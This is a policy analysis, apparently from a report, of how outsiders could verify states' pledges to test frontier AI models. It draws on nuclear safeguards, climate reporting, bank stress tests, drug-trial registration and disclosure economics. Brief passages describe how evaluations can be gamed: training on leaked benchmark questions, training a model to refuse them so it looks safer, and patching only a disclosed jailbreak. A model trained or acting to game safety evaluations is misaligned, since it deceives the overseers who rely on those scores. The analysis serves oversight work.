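| What the public sees | One conclusion for each group of states | The reports and the reviews |

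Readers of the IAEA's statement have to trust the agency, which has earned some of that trust by taking its own measurements. Readers of a climate report don't need to trust the reviewers much, because they can redo the calculations, but they still rely on figures that the government supplied.

Neither combination exists for AI testing. UK AISI is a capable tester and publishes some of its results, but it is part of the government whose promise an outsider wants to check. The EU's AI Office, like the IAEA, receives detailed reports in confidence, but from companies rather than states.

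### Where the comparison with safeguards fails

Nuclear accounting works because removing 20 kg of uranium from a store leaves it 20 kg short. But copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so no inventory check would reveal the copy. A company can also change what a model can do by training it further, without moving anything or building a new facility.

AI models also change faster than nuclear facilities. A state has to tell the IAEA about a relevant change to a facility early enough for inspectors to adjust their procedures. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A yearly public statement modelled on the IAEA's would often describe tests of models that companies had already replaced, and a monthly report might arrive after the release it was meant to precede.

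No international body has a right of access to frontier models. Even the institutes in the international network depend on developers for access, and developers can refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did with UK AISI. The nuclear rules also offer little precedent for the countries that matter most here, because the United States, China and the United Kingdom are nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA applies safeguards only in selected facilities.

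The IAEA looks for activity that a state has promised to avoid. The example pledge instead commits a state to run tests, so an inspector would check the records of the state's own institute. For Heron, those records would show no test for biological misuse, and the inspector could report that the state had fallen short of its pledge without publishing any of the test tasks.

A state's reports would be easier to check for AI in one respect, because a company can't secretly sell a model to the public the way Iraq could hide a plant. An outside checker could compare the companies' announcements with the tests the state had declared. A model that a company uses only internally could stay as hidden as Iraq's programme, though the example pledge doesn't cover a model until its release.

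### Where the comparison with Paris fails

An AI version of the Paris Agreement's emissions reports would have to leave out most test tasks and some scores, because those details can help attackers. Emissions inventories carry no such risk, so governments lose little by publishing them.

Outsiders can also check a climate report against other evidence, such as fuel trade figures and satellite measurements. They can test an AI model too, but usually only after its release and with its safeguards on. They can't repeat the institute's tests on the pre-release version, so they would depend on the state's account for most of what happened.

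The Paris Agreement has states report every two years, which was long enough for o1 to fall far from first place in Epoch AI's ranking. On that timetable, a state could leave a model untested for its whole useful life before a reviewer noticed. Requiring a report with each release, much as California already does for large developers, would avoid this.

Barring reviewers from judging adequacy would be less of a handicap for the example pledge than for a climate target. A reviewer could check whether the state had tested every frontier model before release by looking at particular models and dates, without deciding whether the state had promised enough. But under Paris-style rules, nobody would have the job of judging whether nine days of testing was enough for Heron. A state could then technically keep its pledge by running one short test on every model.

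## Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

Most reasons for keeping a test result secret apply to only a few parts of it. For example, a good reason to hide the test tasks may not justify hiding the date.

### Helping attackers

A published result helps an attacker only if it contains new information the attacker can use and nobody has dealt with the problem before publication. A working jailbreak meets these conditions until the developer blocks it. Detailed biology tasks with their answers may meet them for much longer, because a sound laboratory procedure still works after the tested model is no longer in use.

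The case for hiding scores is weaker, at least for hacking. Once a model is on sale, a hacker can try it and soon see whether an attack works, so a published score adds little. In biology, a novice might need weeks in a laboratory to discover that a model's advice was wrong, so a report that one model gives reliable advice on a particular step could save them a lot of wasted effort.

This is a reason to publish biology scores in less detail than cyber scores, as UK AISI has done, but not a reason to hide that a model was tested for biological misuse.

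### What a government can detect

Governments also worry that an adversary could infer from a test what their security agencies know. This can happen only if the test draws on secret knowledge, such as an attack technique that an agency has learned to spot, and the published part reveals it. Publishing the tasks or specialists' comments on them could plausibly do this, and even Hickok, who criticised the secrecy of the US order, accepts the argument for withholding those. A total such as 22 out of 40 reveals much less, because readers don't know what the 40 tasks were.

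A list of tested areas could reveal a gap in a government's testing. If a government announced that it tested only for cyber and biological misuse, an adversary might guess that it had no chemical test. But a state that has made the example pledge has already named its two areas, so confirming that it tested a model in both reveals nothing new.

### Keeping a test usable

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, the American government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that their answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half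 the questions correctly on average. The best model scored about 67%. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway.

Scale kept the questions secret. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions and not the subject. Scale has an interest in saying so, since it hopes to build more tests for the government. But OpenAI raised a similar concern about its own result, warning that Astra might have seen some of the browser flaws in ExploitBench during training.

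Suppose a model can answer half of the 600 questions without having seen them, and 200 of the questions then leak into its training data with the right answers. It would get those 200 right, plus half of the other 400, for a total of 400. Its score would rise from 50% to 67%, level with the best models, although it would be no better at chemistry.

A leak can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer that wanted a low score could train the model to refuse the 200 leaked questions. The model would then answer only 200 questions correctly, or 33%, but would still help anyone who asked a slightly different question. After a leak, an outsider can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

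This is a strong argument for hiding the questions, but it applies to almost nothing else. Scale itself published the number of questions, their subjects, how it prepared them and the average scores. The argument also stops applying once a tester retires a test, although some of the questions may still be too dangerous to publish.

Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes, such as the telltale variable name in OpenAI's protein test, harder to find. Showing a sample of the questions to a regulator in confidence, as the EU Code requires, would allow some checking without spoiling the test.

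### What happened when the Federal Reserve opened its test

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has spent the past two years arguing over how much to reveal about its tests of large banks. Each year it estimates how these banks would cope with a severe recession, and in June it publishes the projected losses, revenue and capital of every bank tested, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and a bank that does badly in the test has to hold more of it. For years the Federal Reserve published the results but only a partial description of the models that produced them.

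In the 2025 proposal, the central bank released the equations, variables and coefficients of these models and offered to publish major changes for comment. It would also publish a draft of each year's hypothetical recession. It expected this to increase public confidence that the tests were fair, prompt suggestions for improving the models, help banks plan and better inform investors. Stephen Miran, a Fed governor, supported the plan and argued that the test had never faced rigorous outside scrutiny, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

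Another governor, Michael Barr, opposed it. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimated. For example, two kinds of loan might lose 8% and 5% of their value in a recession, while the model predicts 5% for both. The riskier loans normally pay more interest, so a bank that knew the equations could move $10 billion into them from the safer loans. Its test result would stay the same, but it would lose an extra $300 million in a real recession.

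Barr also expected banks to object to whatever raised their capital requirements and stay quiet about whatever lowered them, so that public comment would gradually weaken the test. He thought they would invest less in their own risk management and copy the central bank's models, and that nobody could "un-disclose" the details once they were published.

Barr's side lost when the governors approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are broadly the same as the proposals, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from the Brazilian news site TNOnline. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years, and it expects capital requirements to vary about half as much from year to year. Trade groups for the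 banks then dropped a lawsuit over the tests, Hill (2026) reported on 3 December in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*.

It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models. The closest evidence is a complaint by Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, that the tests were already stagnating because the central bank wanted to keep capital requirements at old levels instead of using that year's results. One delay while the rules were changing is weak evidence of stagnation, but it does show that public review takes time. An AI institute could hardly wait for an annual round of comments when a flagship model can be out of date within months.

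Barr's worry about gaming probably applies more strongly to AI, because a developer can train a model on a list of test questions more easily than a bank can rearrange its loans to exploit a published equation. The fairness argument applies less strongly. Banks could reasonably object that a secret formula decided how much capital they needed, but AI test results rarely have automatic consequences. If a government restricted a company's model because of a secret test, the company would have the same complaint, but officials could answer it by explaining the result to the company in confidence, without publishing the questions.

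An institute can publish test tasks later but can't take them back once they are public, which is a good reason to be cautious. But if it waits, buyers and legislators have to make decisions in the meantime without that information.

### Trade secrets and willingness to cooperate

Information is a trade secret only if competitors don't already have it and would gain from it. Details of a model's architecture qualify. The date of a test may qualify before the release, because competitors could use it to guess when the company will launch, but not once the model is on sale. Competitors can usually run a public benchmark on a released model themselves, so the score isn't much of a secret either.

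A company may also want to hide a result because it is embarrassing. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold sensitive commercial information, but a finding that a safeguard failed would be useful mainly to customers, and competitors would learn little from it about building a better model.

The argument about cooperation is more serious. Developers voluntarily let institutes test their models, and may stop if the institutes publish too much. Suppose an institute could test twelve models a year in confidence, but only eight if it published its findings. Publishing would still do more good if tests help mainly by informing people outside the developer. But if they help mainly because developers quietly fix what the testers find, confidential testing would be better, since problems could be found in four more models.

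There is little evidence of how developers react to publication. In September 2026 UK AISI published awkward findings about GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but this is a reason to withhold results only if earlier reports led to that decision. CAISSI, the American centre, is more secretive and has agreements with five developers, while the American models in UK AISI's reports all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Secrecy may have helped CAISSI sign more companies, but they may also have signed because it is part of their home government.

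The argument that developers will not tolerate publication could apply to any layer of information, whatever the effects of releasing it. An institute can test this argument by asking a developer what it would accept. A developer that objects to publishing scores may well accept a public record of test dates and the areas tested, especially if the two sides agree on it before testing starts. Secrecy may also make companies more candid, but there is no direct evidence of that for AI.

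The experience of drug companies and banks doesn't settle the question, since neither can refuse to take part. An American drug company must give the regulator its trial results before it can sell a drug, and the law requires the banks' stress tests. If AI testing became compulsory, the cooperation argument would lose most of its force, though companies could still be slow or unhelpful.

### Which layers the reasons cover

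The table shows how the reasons apply to each layer of a result. The layer for method and access has three rows because the reasons apply differently to each. The table leaves out cooperation, which depends on the developer.

| Layer | Security | Keeping the test usable | Trade secrets | What outsiders gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Rarely | No | Only before the model is announced | They can count tested and untested models |
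| Date and model version | Rarely | No | Until release | They can check that the test came first |
| Areas tested | Rarely | No | Rarely | They can see whether anyone skipped cyber or biology |
| Test items | Often | Yes | Sometimes | They can find faulty questions |
| Elicitation methods (ways of drawing out a model's full ability) | Often | Partly | Sometimes | They can repeat the test |
| Testers' time and access | Rarely | No | Sometimes, for technical details | They can judge how far to trust a low score |
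| Scores | Sometimes, mainly in biology | Rarely | Rarely after release | They can compare models |
| Judgement of risk | Sometimes | No | Rarely | They can ask why the release went ahead |
| Changes afterwards | Until the repair works | No | Sometimes | They can see whether the test mattered |

Security and commercial reasons for withholding results are strongest for test items and elicitation methods. They rarely apply to the first three rows, at least after release, and those rows matter most for judging whether a state has tested all its companies' models. People can reasonably disagree about whether to publish scores and risk judgements, particularly about biology.

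### Finding errors

Outsiders who want to check a score need to know how the tester got it. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the public AI results they checked lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as how the tester prompted the model. For a typical benchmark, the public documentation covered only 10.7% of what they looked for. A bare score is much harder to correct than the task-by-task figures in the joint reports of 2024.

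The information most useful for checking a score is often the information that needs protection, so finding errors conflicts directly with the reasons for secrecy. Outsiders can find another kind of error, a missing result, with only a complete list of the tests.

The best evidence on missing results comes from medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, requires drug companies to register every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, and to say beforehand how they will analyse the data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each trial.

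| The FDA's reading | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's reading | Published as positive despite the FDA's reading | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones (48 of 51) looked positive. The drugs' average effect also appeared 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's records.

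Of the 51 published trials, 14 (27%) had unfavourable results, but only three (6%) were reported that way. Articles on the other 11 presented a favourable secondary result as if it were the main one, and nine of these left out the main result altogether. Another 22 unfavourable trials went unpublished. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the bias came from companies not submitting results and how much from journals rejecting them.

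A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For older antidepressants, they had accurately reported 11% of the negative trials. The newer drugs' effect was exaggerated by 0.05 on a standard scale, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs.

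Between the approvals of the older and newer drugs, new rules required companies to register trials publicly (2005) and report the results (2007). The rules probably helped, but the comparison can't prove it, because there were only 30 newer trials and they were about three times as large as the older ones. Five of the eight negative trials that journals didn't report accurately tested one drug, vilazodone. All five went unpublished, and the paper lists no registry number for any of them.

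The mechanism carries over to AI, since developers also choose which results to put in their system cards, and no journal editor reviews the choice. The size of the bias differs, because a drug company nearly always wants a positive trial, whereas an AI developer may have mixed feelings about a high hacking score, which worries governments but attracts some customers. Developers are more likely to hide a failed safeguard than a high hacking score, so results from safeguard tests are probably the ones most often missing.

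Turner's team could measure the bias only because the FDA had a complete record that outsiders could access. The team got the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests, and the reviews of the other four from the FDA's website. No AI regulator gives outsiders a comparable record.

Results are also less useful when published late. The first of the 12 drugs went on sale in the US in the late 1980s, and the comparison appeared in 2008. A delay of two decades would be far too long for anyone choosing an AI model, although even an old record could show that a state had skipped some tests.

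### Giving buyers and legislators something to act on

Publishing test results helps buyers only if they can identify the model, compare it with others, and choose something else. Bank stress tests meet similar conditions for investors, because every bank faces the same hypothetical recession, investors see results for named banks, and they can sell their shares within minutes.

Researchers have measured whether investors learn anything from the results. The average change in share prices is a poor guide, because good news about one bank offsets bad news about another. If two banks' shares rise by 3% and two others' fall by 3%, the average change is zero even though the news affected all four. New York Fed researchers, writing in Liberty Street Economics, therefore ignore direction and average the size of the movements over the three days around an announcement, which gives 3% in this example.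 They also check whether investors trade more than usual.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found larger share price movements and heavier trading when the Federal Reserve published its bank test results, especially for riskier banks with more debt. They also found that tested banks attracted more stock analysts, but the analysts' forecasts didn't become more accurate. In a later analysis quoted in DS News, Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller found that investors' reactions remained significant in more recent years.

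Peristiani, Morgan and Savino studied the first US bank stress test, held during the financial crisis, and found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would be short of capital but not by how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected lost more value. Heitz and Wheeler describe the wider research, including studies of European tests, as mixed on how informative the announcements were.

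The finding about shortfalls is the most useful for AI. People who follow the industry can often guess that a new flagship model will be better at hacking than the last one, but not by how much. They would learn little from a statement that an institute tested the model and found "increased capability", and more from a score they could compare with those of earlier models.

The rest applies less well to AI. AI tests differ between developers, so buyers have less to compare. A hospital that has built its software around one model can't switch quickly, and many of the people at risk from a cyberattack have never bought the model. They depend on legislators, who can act on less detailed information. A legislator deciding whether to make testing compulsory would find it very useful to know that a public body had tested five of the nine frontier models released that year, even without any scores.

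### Pressure to repair faults

Publicity adds pressure to fix a fault only when the developer wouldn't have fixed it after a private warning. UK AISI's practice of sharing weaknesses with developers relies on them often acting on such warnings. If a developer doesn't, customers and journalists who know about the fault can press the company to act.

The pressure may lead a developer to seem to fix a problem without fixing it. Barr expected banks to make temporary changes around the time of the test to look safer. A developer could similarly block the one jailbreak an institute described and leave others like it open. A second test with new methods would show whether the problem was fixed.

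The Federal Reserve reports that the banks it stress-tests have more than doubled their capital relative to their risks since 2009. This offers some encouragement for publishing test results, but it is hard to say how much publicity contributed, because the Fed also raised the legal minimum over the same period. That would have forced many banks to hold more capital even if the results had been secret.

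### Learning from other institutes

Institutes can improve their tests by learning from each other's mistakes. To do so, they need details of the testing method more than the scores, including which tasks were faulty and which instructions got the best performance from a model. Members of the international network can exchange these details in confidence, so this is mainly an argument for sharing between governments. University researchers, private evaluators and institutes outside the network would still have to rely on what the members publish.

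## What an outsider can conclude about a state's pledge

To judge a testing pledge, an outsider has to combine records that different people hold. The table lists the cases roughly from most open to most closed and shows what the public can learn about each of the five questions.

| Case | Who sees the results | Which models | When | By whom | How thoroughly | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
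| Joint US–UK reports, 2024 | The public, except for British biology results | Two, with no full list | Before release | Two public bodies | Cyber fairly well; biology mostly laboratory skills | None on record |
| Developers' system cards | The public, as far as the developer chooses | Those the company reports on | Mostly before release | The developer, private testers, sometimes UK AISI | Often extensive, but outsiders may get only days | Safeguards the company says it added |
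| UK AISI's own reports | The public in part; otherwise government and developers | At least eight before release, with no full list | Before release | A public body | Cyber in depth; biology only in pooled form | Mostly unknown |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The public gets summaries; officials get internal-use reports | Close to a full list for large developers | Reports due by release; test dates may be missing | The developer and testers it chooses | Summaries only | Fines for breaking reporting rules |
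| EU model reports | The AI Office, in confidence | The AI Office should have a list | Reports due around release | The developer and testers it chooses | The AI Office can judge | Not public |
| US government tests since June 2026 | Government only | A few that companies or the press have named | Some before release, dates unknown | CAISSI and the NSA | Unknown | Visible restrictions, without the reasons |
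| An outside report that a developer blocks | The tester and the developer | Known only if someone announces the test | Dates at most | Sometimes known | Unknown | Unknown |

Combining the cases helps a little because each lacks different information. California's transparency reports give something close to a list of releases, and UK AISI's reports show that a public body tested some of those models. An outsider could mark every model on the list that UK AISI or the developer says a public body tested before release. This might settle whether a model was tested for cyber misuse in a fair number of cases, but for biological misuse in very few.

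Developers' statements can add names to the list. In a Fortune article, Forlini (2026) reports that the US government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had also let the government use 3.5 Flash Cyber before launch. So officials had some contact with both models, but a government can have access to a model without testing it, or test it only for hacking.

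### Kept, broken, or cannot be determined

For each frontier model, the evidence may show that a public body tested it for cyber and biological misuse before release, show that no public body did, or leave the question open. An outsider can conclude that a state has kept the example pledge if the evidence shows such a test for every model on a complete list, and that it has broken the pledge if the evidence shows that even one model was released without such a test. In all other cases the verdict is "cannot be determined".

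One admission is therefore enough to conclude that a state has broken its pledge. A missing report isn't enough, because the public body may have tested the model and published nothing. A missing report is evidence of a broken pledge only if the state has said that it publishes a report, or at least a register entry, for every test.

No state in the table would get "kept", and most would get "cannot be determined". If the United States had been under the example pledge in 2024, its verdict would depend on whether British tests counted. US AISI wrote that it had not tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's knowledge of biological weapons, so if only American tests counted, that would probably be enough for "broken". If British tests counted too, the verdict would be "cannot be determined", because UK AISI had assessed the model's biological abilities but didn't publish what it found.

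The US government has published no comparable admission about any American model in 2026, so the verdict on its pledge is "cannot be determined" even without British help. Its record looks better than in 2024 partly because it stopped publishing.

### The same tests with different verdicts

Suppose two states run the same tests on the nine frontier models that their companies release in a year. One publishes an entry for each model, with the date of the test and the areas it covered, and the other publishes nothing.

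| What both states did | Verdict on the open state | Verdict on the silent state |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all nine models for both kinds of misuse before release | Kept | Cannot be determined |
| Did the same for eight, but skipped biology for the ninth | Broken | Cannot be determined |
| Tested none | Broken | Cannot be determined |

The silent state gets the same verdict whatever it does. In the second row, the open state tested conscientiously but made one mistake, and it gets the worst verdict. Anyone who only counted broken promises would rate it below a silent state that tested nothing.

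Outsiders can reduce this unfairness by giving a coverage rate with the verdict. The open state in the second row fully tested eight of nine models, or 89%. The silent state's rate is unknown and could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Readers can then see that the open state has a small known fault, while the silent state's faults could be of any size.

An official who expects headlines about broken promises still has a reason to publish nothing. Whether this avoids the headlines depends on what outsiders conclude from the silence.

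### Why silence can be bad news

Economists studied this question in markets, where sellers know more about their products than buyers do. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label it or not, but can't lie, because the buyer will open the box and count. If the box has no label, a sensible buyer assumes it is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller can't gain by being vague and might as well reveal the true number.

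Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about a product but cannot misreport any. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman conceals is unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything that matters to the buyer.

The same reasoning would apply to states if they could publish their test records at no cost and outsiders could check them. If each state's testing were graded from 0, for no tests, to 1, for thorough tests of every model, and every grade were equally common, outsiders would rate each state at the average, 0.5, when all were silent. Every state above 0.5 could then improve its rating by publishing. Once those states had published, the silent ones would average 0.25, so states above 0.25 would publish too. This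 would continue until only states at the very bottom had nothing to gain from publishing. Under these conditions, a law requiring states to disclose would add little to a rule against lying.

Governments don't behave like this. Most say little about their tests, and outsiders don't treat every silent government as one that never tests, so at least one of the conditions must fail.

### When some states cannot disclose

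Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, some managers have nothing to disclose, and investors can't tell them from managers who are hiding bad news. Investors therefore treat silence as weaker evidence of bad news, so managers with fairly bad news can stay silent too.

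A state might publish nothing about its AI testing because a secrecy law forbids it, rather than because its testing is poor. Suppose such laws bind a share *q* of states, whatever the quality of their testing, and outsiders know *q* but not which states it includes. Suppose also that the other states publish only when doing so raises outsiders' estimate of their testing. These states will then publish if the quality of their testing is above some cutoff *t* and stay silent if it is below.

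The silent group therefore contains all the barred states, which average ½, and the free states below the cutoff, which average *t*/2. Outsiders rate a silent state at the average for the whole group:

rating for silence = [*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*) × *t* × *t*/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

A free state exactly at the cutoff gets the same rating whether it publishes or not, so the rating for silence must equal *t*. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

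(1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0

The positive solution is *t* = (√*q* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). Because 1 − *q* is the same as (1 − √*q*)(1 + √*q*), this simplifies to

*t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*)

If secrecy laws bar a quarter of states from disclosing their grades, √*q* is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Out of 100 states, the laws bar 25, whose average grade is 0.5. Of the other 75, the 25 with grades below one third choose not to disclose them, and their average is one sixth. The 50 silent states together average one third, so outsiders give each of them that rating.

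Outsiders therefore give a barred state that deserves 0.9 a score of one third, the same score they give a free state that tests nothing. On average, barred states score a sixth of the scale lower than they deserve because outsiders group them with hiding states, which score a sixth higher than they deserve. One third is the correct average for the group, but it is wrong for nearly every state in it.

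The rating is an estimate for the average silent state, and it doesn't show that any particular one broke its pledge. An outsider can expect little from a silent state and still write "cannot be determined" without contradiction.

A state that publishes mediocre results now does better than a silent one, provided outsiders are sceptical of silence. A free state at 0.4 is rated 0.4 if it publishes and one third if it doesn't. If outsiders instead rated every silent state at 0.5, free states below 0.5 would lower their ratings by publishing, so they would all stay silent. The silent group would then contain 62.5 of the 100 states and average only 0.35, so outsiders would overrate it by 0.15.

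### What this means for security exemptions

In the model, if a share *q* of states has a real exemption and a share *t* of the others stays silent to pass as exempt, the silent share of all states, *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*, is exactly √*q*.

| States that a secrecy law bars | Rating for silence | States that stay silent | Silent states that could have published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
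| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

If 1% of states are barred from disclosing, nine in ten silent states are hiding something. Outsiders rate silent states so low, though, that only states that test very poorly gain by staying silent. As more states are barred, outsiders rate silent states higher, and more states hide. The number hiding peaks when a quarter of states are barred.

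So an exemption withholds the information it protects and also gives cover to states that don't need it. States that test well in secret have the most to gain from limiting the exemption. If outsiders could see which states were barred from disclosing, they would rate those states at 0.5 and treat every other silent state with the apple buyer's full suspicion. A state can partly show whether it is barred by publishing its secrecy rule, the kinds of information the rule covers, and the reason for covering each.

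Secrecy laws can also cover some parts of a result and not others. If they barred states from publishing test tasks but let them name the tested models after release, an outsider could conclude very little from a state's silence about the tasks but would have reason to be suspicious if it withheld the names.

Bot Mutiny reports that the American government, by contrast, told Protect Democracy that it couldn't separate out any part of its 60 pages of records for release. But the court case produced an index, so outsiders can at least identify specific documents that the government is withholding.

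It also isn't clear that the United States belongs among the states barred from publishing. CAISI's staff can't publish against orders, but the president could change those orders. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share its findings with the public, though analysts quoted by Hindustan Times thought this unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. A state that bars itself from publishing has chosen silence, if indirectly. Outsiders should be more suspicious of a rule that a government wrote for its own tests than of an old law it can't easily change. Such a rule doesn't prove that the testing was bad, since models had become much better at hacking by then, which is a good reason to write one.

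### Where the assumptions fail

In Grossman's model, buyers can check what the seller told them. He contrasts claims like the number of oranges in a crate with the claim that a product will "make the buyer happy", which no third party can check. A statement that a public body tested a model on 12 May is closer to the first kind, at least if someone can inspect the records, while "We tested it thoroughly" is closer to the second. Outsiders can't check a score on held-out tasks either, so a dishonest state could announce a good one. When states can easily lie, a published result is weak evidence, and states that stay silent face less pressure to publish.

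Grossman suggests warranties as a substitute in cases like this. Buyers may not be able to judge how well a maker built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a maker that offers only a partial warranty arouses suspicion. Similarly, a state could promise to open its test records to an independent inquiry if a released model contributed to serious harm. A state that had tested carefully would risk less by making that promise than one that had skipped its tests. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. The harm an AI model does also depends on who attacks whom, so a model could contribute to serious harm even if the state's tests were excellent.

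Outsiders also need to notice when a state has left something out. Milgrom admits that his result assumes an extreme form of checking, in which the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". A state that says it tested every frontier model makes this kind of claim, and nobody can check it without a list of releases.

Another of Milgrom's results applies to partial reports. If the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a state has graded its tests of ten models and publishes three grades, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A reader should assume that each of the other seven is 0.6 or lower. A reader who doesn't know there were ten tests can't make this correction and would probably take the three grades as typical.

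Some silent states may have nothing definite to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but stays silent about low quality, so buyers can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. AI tests could easily be inconclusive too, since outside testers often have only a few days. A state could avoid the confusion by announcing that a test was inconclusive, which would take little effort and give attackers almost no useful information.

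Barred and free states may also differ in how well they test. Secrecy laws often cover security agencies, which may be the better testers. If the barred quarter averaged 0.7 instead of 0.5, the cutoff would rise from one third to about 0.43, and more weak testers could pass as barred states. If barred states tested badly because nobody oversaw them, the cutoff would fall.

Grossman allows a product to have many characteristics, but he assumes that all buyers are identical, so he can rank every product by what they would pay. Outsiders judging a pledge differ in what they value, so they have no such single scale. One state might give every model a one-day test while another tests half its models for a month. People would reasonably disagree about which was better, and each state could publish only the figure that favored it.

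The finding that Heron, the hypothetical model, completed 22 of 40 hacking tasks is evidence both that the state's institute did serious work and that one of its companies built something dangerous. A government would publish the finding if it wanted to look like a careful tester, but not if it wanted to promote its industry.

Publishing may harm a state even when no law forbids it. Suppose no state is barred from publishing, but each loses *c*, on the same scale, if it publishes, because of the security risk or a quarrel with a developer. A state at the cutoff gets *t* − *c* from publishing and *t*/2 from silence, so the cutoff is 2*c*. If *c* is 0.1, states below 0.2 stay silent. If *c* is 0.5, no state gains by publishing, so outsiders rate every state at 0.5 and learn nothing from silence. Governments that really believe publication is dangerous may be in that position, and an outsider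 has to find out whether they believe it.

Leaks might not help outsiders judge a state's pledge. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information has a downside for the discloser, better information from another source can leave an audience worse off. The intuition is that a good tester who expects the truth to come out anyway has less reason to publish it. This effect holds only under some conditions, and leaks about a state that would never have published can hardly make things worse.

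Finally, a state has to care about its rating. Milgrom describes an outcome in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside as unnatural because a buyer wouldn't ignore precise information. That is fair for a buyer spending money, but citizens who distrust everything their government publishes about AI might well ignore even precise reports, and officials would then have little reason to publish them.

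### Who the outsider is

A citizen usually sees only the public layers of a result, and so has to conclude "cannot be determined" more often than anyone else. Car buyers, by contrast, rarely have to guess what a lack of published results means, because the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public, as the Associated Press points out in its article on CAISSI.

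Citizens who use AI at work need to know more than whether a model passed its tests. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, from Homeland Security News Wire, a critic of the American framework explains that a credible outside evaluation helps a company that deploys a model tell whether a later failure was its own mistake or a fault in the model. The critic also expects secrecy to make people suspect favouritism whenever the government clears a model. That seems right, but the critic goes too far in claiming that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is "worse than no framework at all". The claim may be true if the only purpose is to reassure the public, but secret tests can still find faults that developers then repair.

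An allied institute can know much more than the public. Members of the international network can share findings in confidence, so a partner might be able to conclude that a state kept its pledge when citizens can't. An ally also knows the state's secrecy rules better, and with the right clearances it can often tell whether the law really prevents an answer. In the model, an unexplained silence towards an ally is therefore a much worse sign than the same silence towards the public.

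Allies aren't guaranteed access, though. When the White House finished its framework in August, US allies were among those waiting to see the rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which the framework covers, had already commented on a draft, so they knew more about it than allied governments did.

Allies also have reasons not to share their conclusions. UK AISI depends on American developers for most of the models it tests and works with its American counterpart. Only an unusually independent institute would announce that a partner had broken a promise, especially if the partner had shared the evidence in confidence. Citizens therefore can't conclude much from an ally's silence, and have reason to treat its praise with some caution.

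A rival state starts out distrustful and may dismiss a published report as propaganda unless it can check the details, but these are the details a government has most reason to keep from a rival. Rivals can also read anything a government publishes for its citizens, so the harm they might do with it makes informing the public riskier. States limit what they tell nuclear inspectors out of the same fear, as Iran's complaints show.

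The rival can also test the released model. If the model readily helps with cyberattacks, the rival learns that nobody fixed the problem, but not whether anyone tested for it. The difference matters to a rival deciding whether to keep its own testing pledge. A state that tested the model and released it anyway did so knowingly, while a state that never tested may not know what its companies are selling and might welcome a warning.

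## Showing that a test took place without publishing its results

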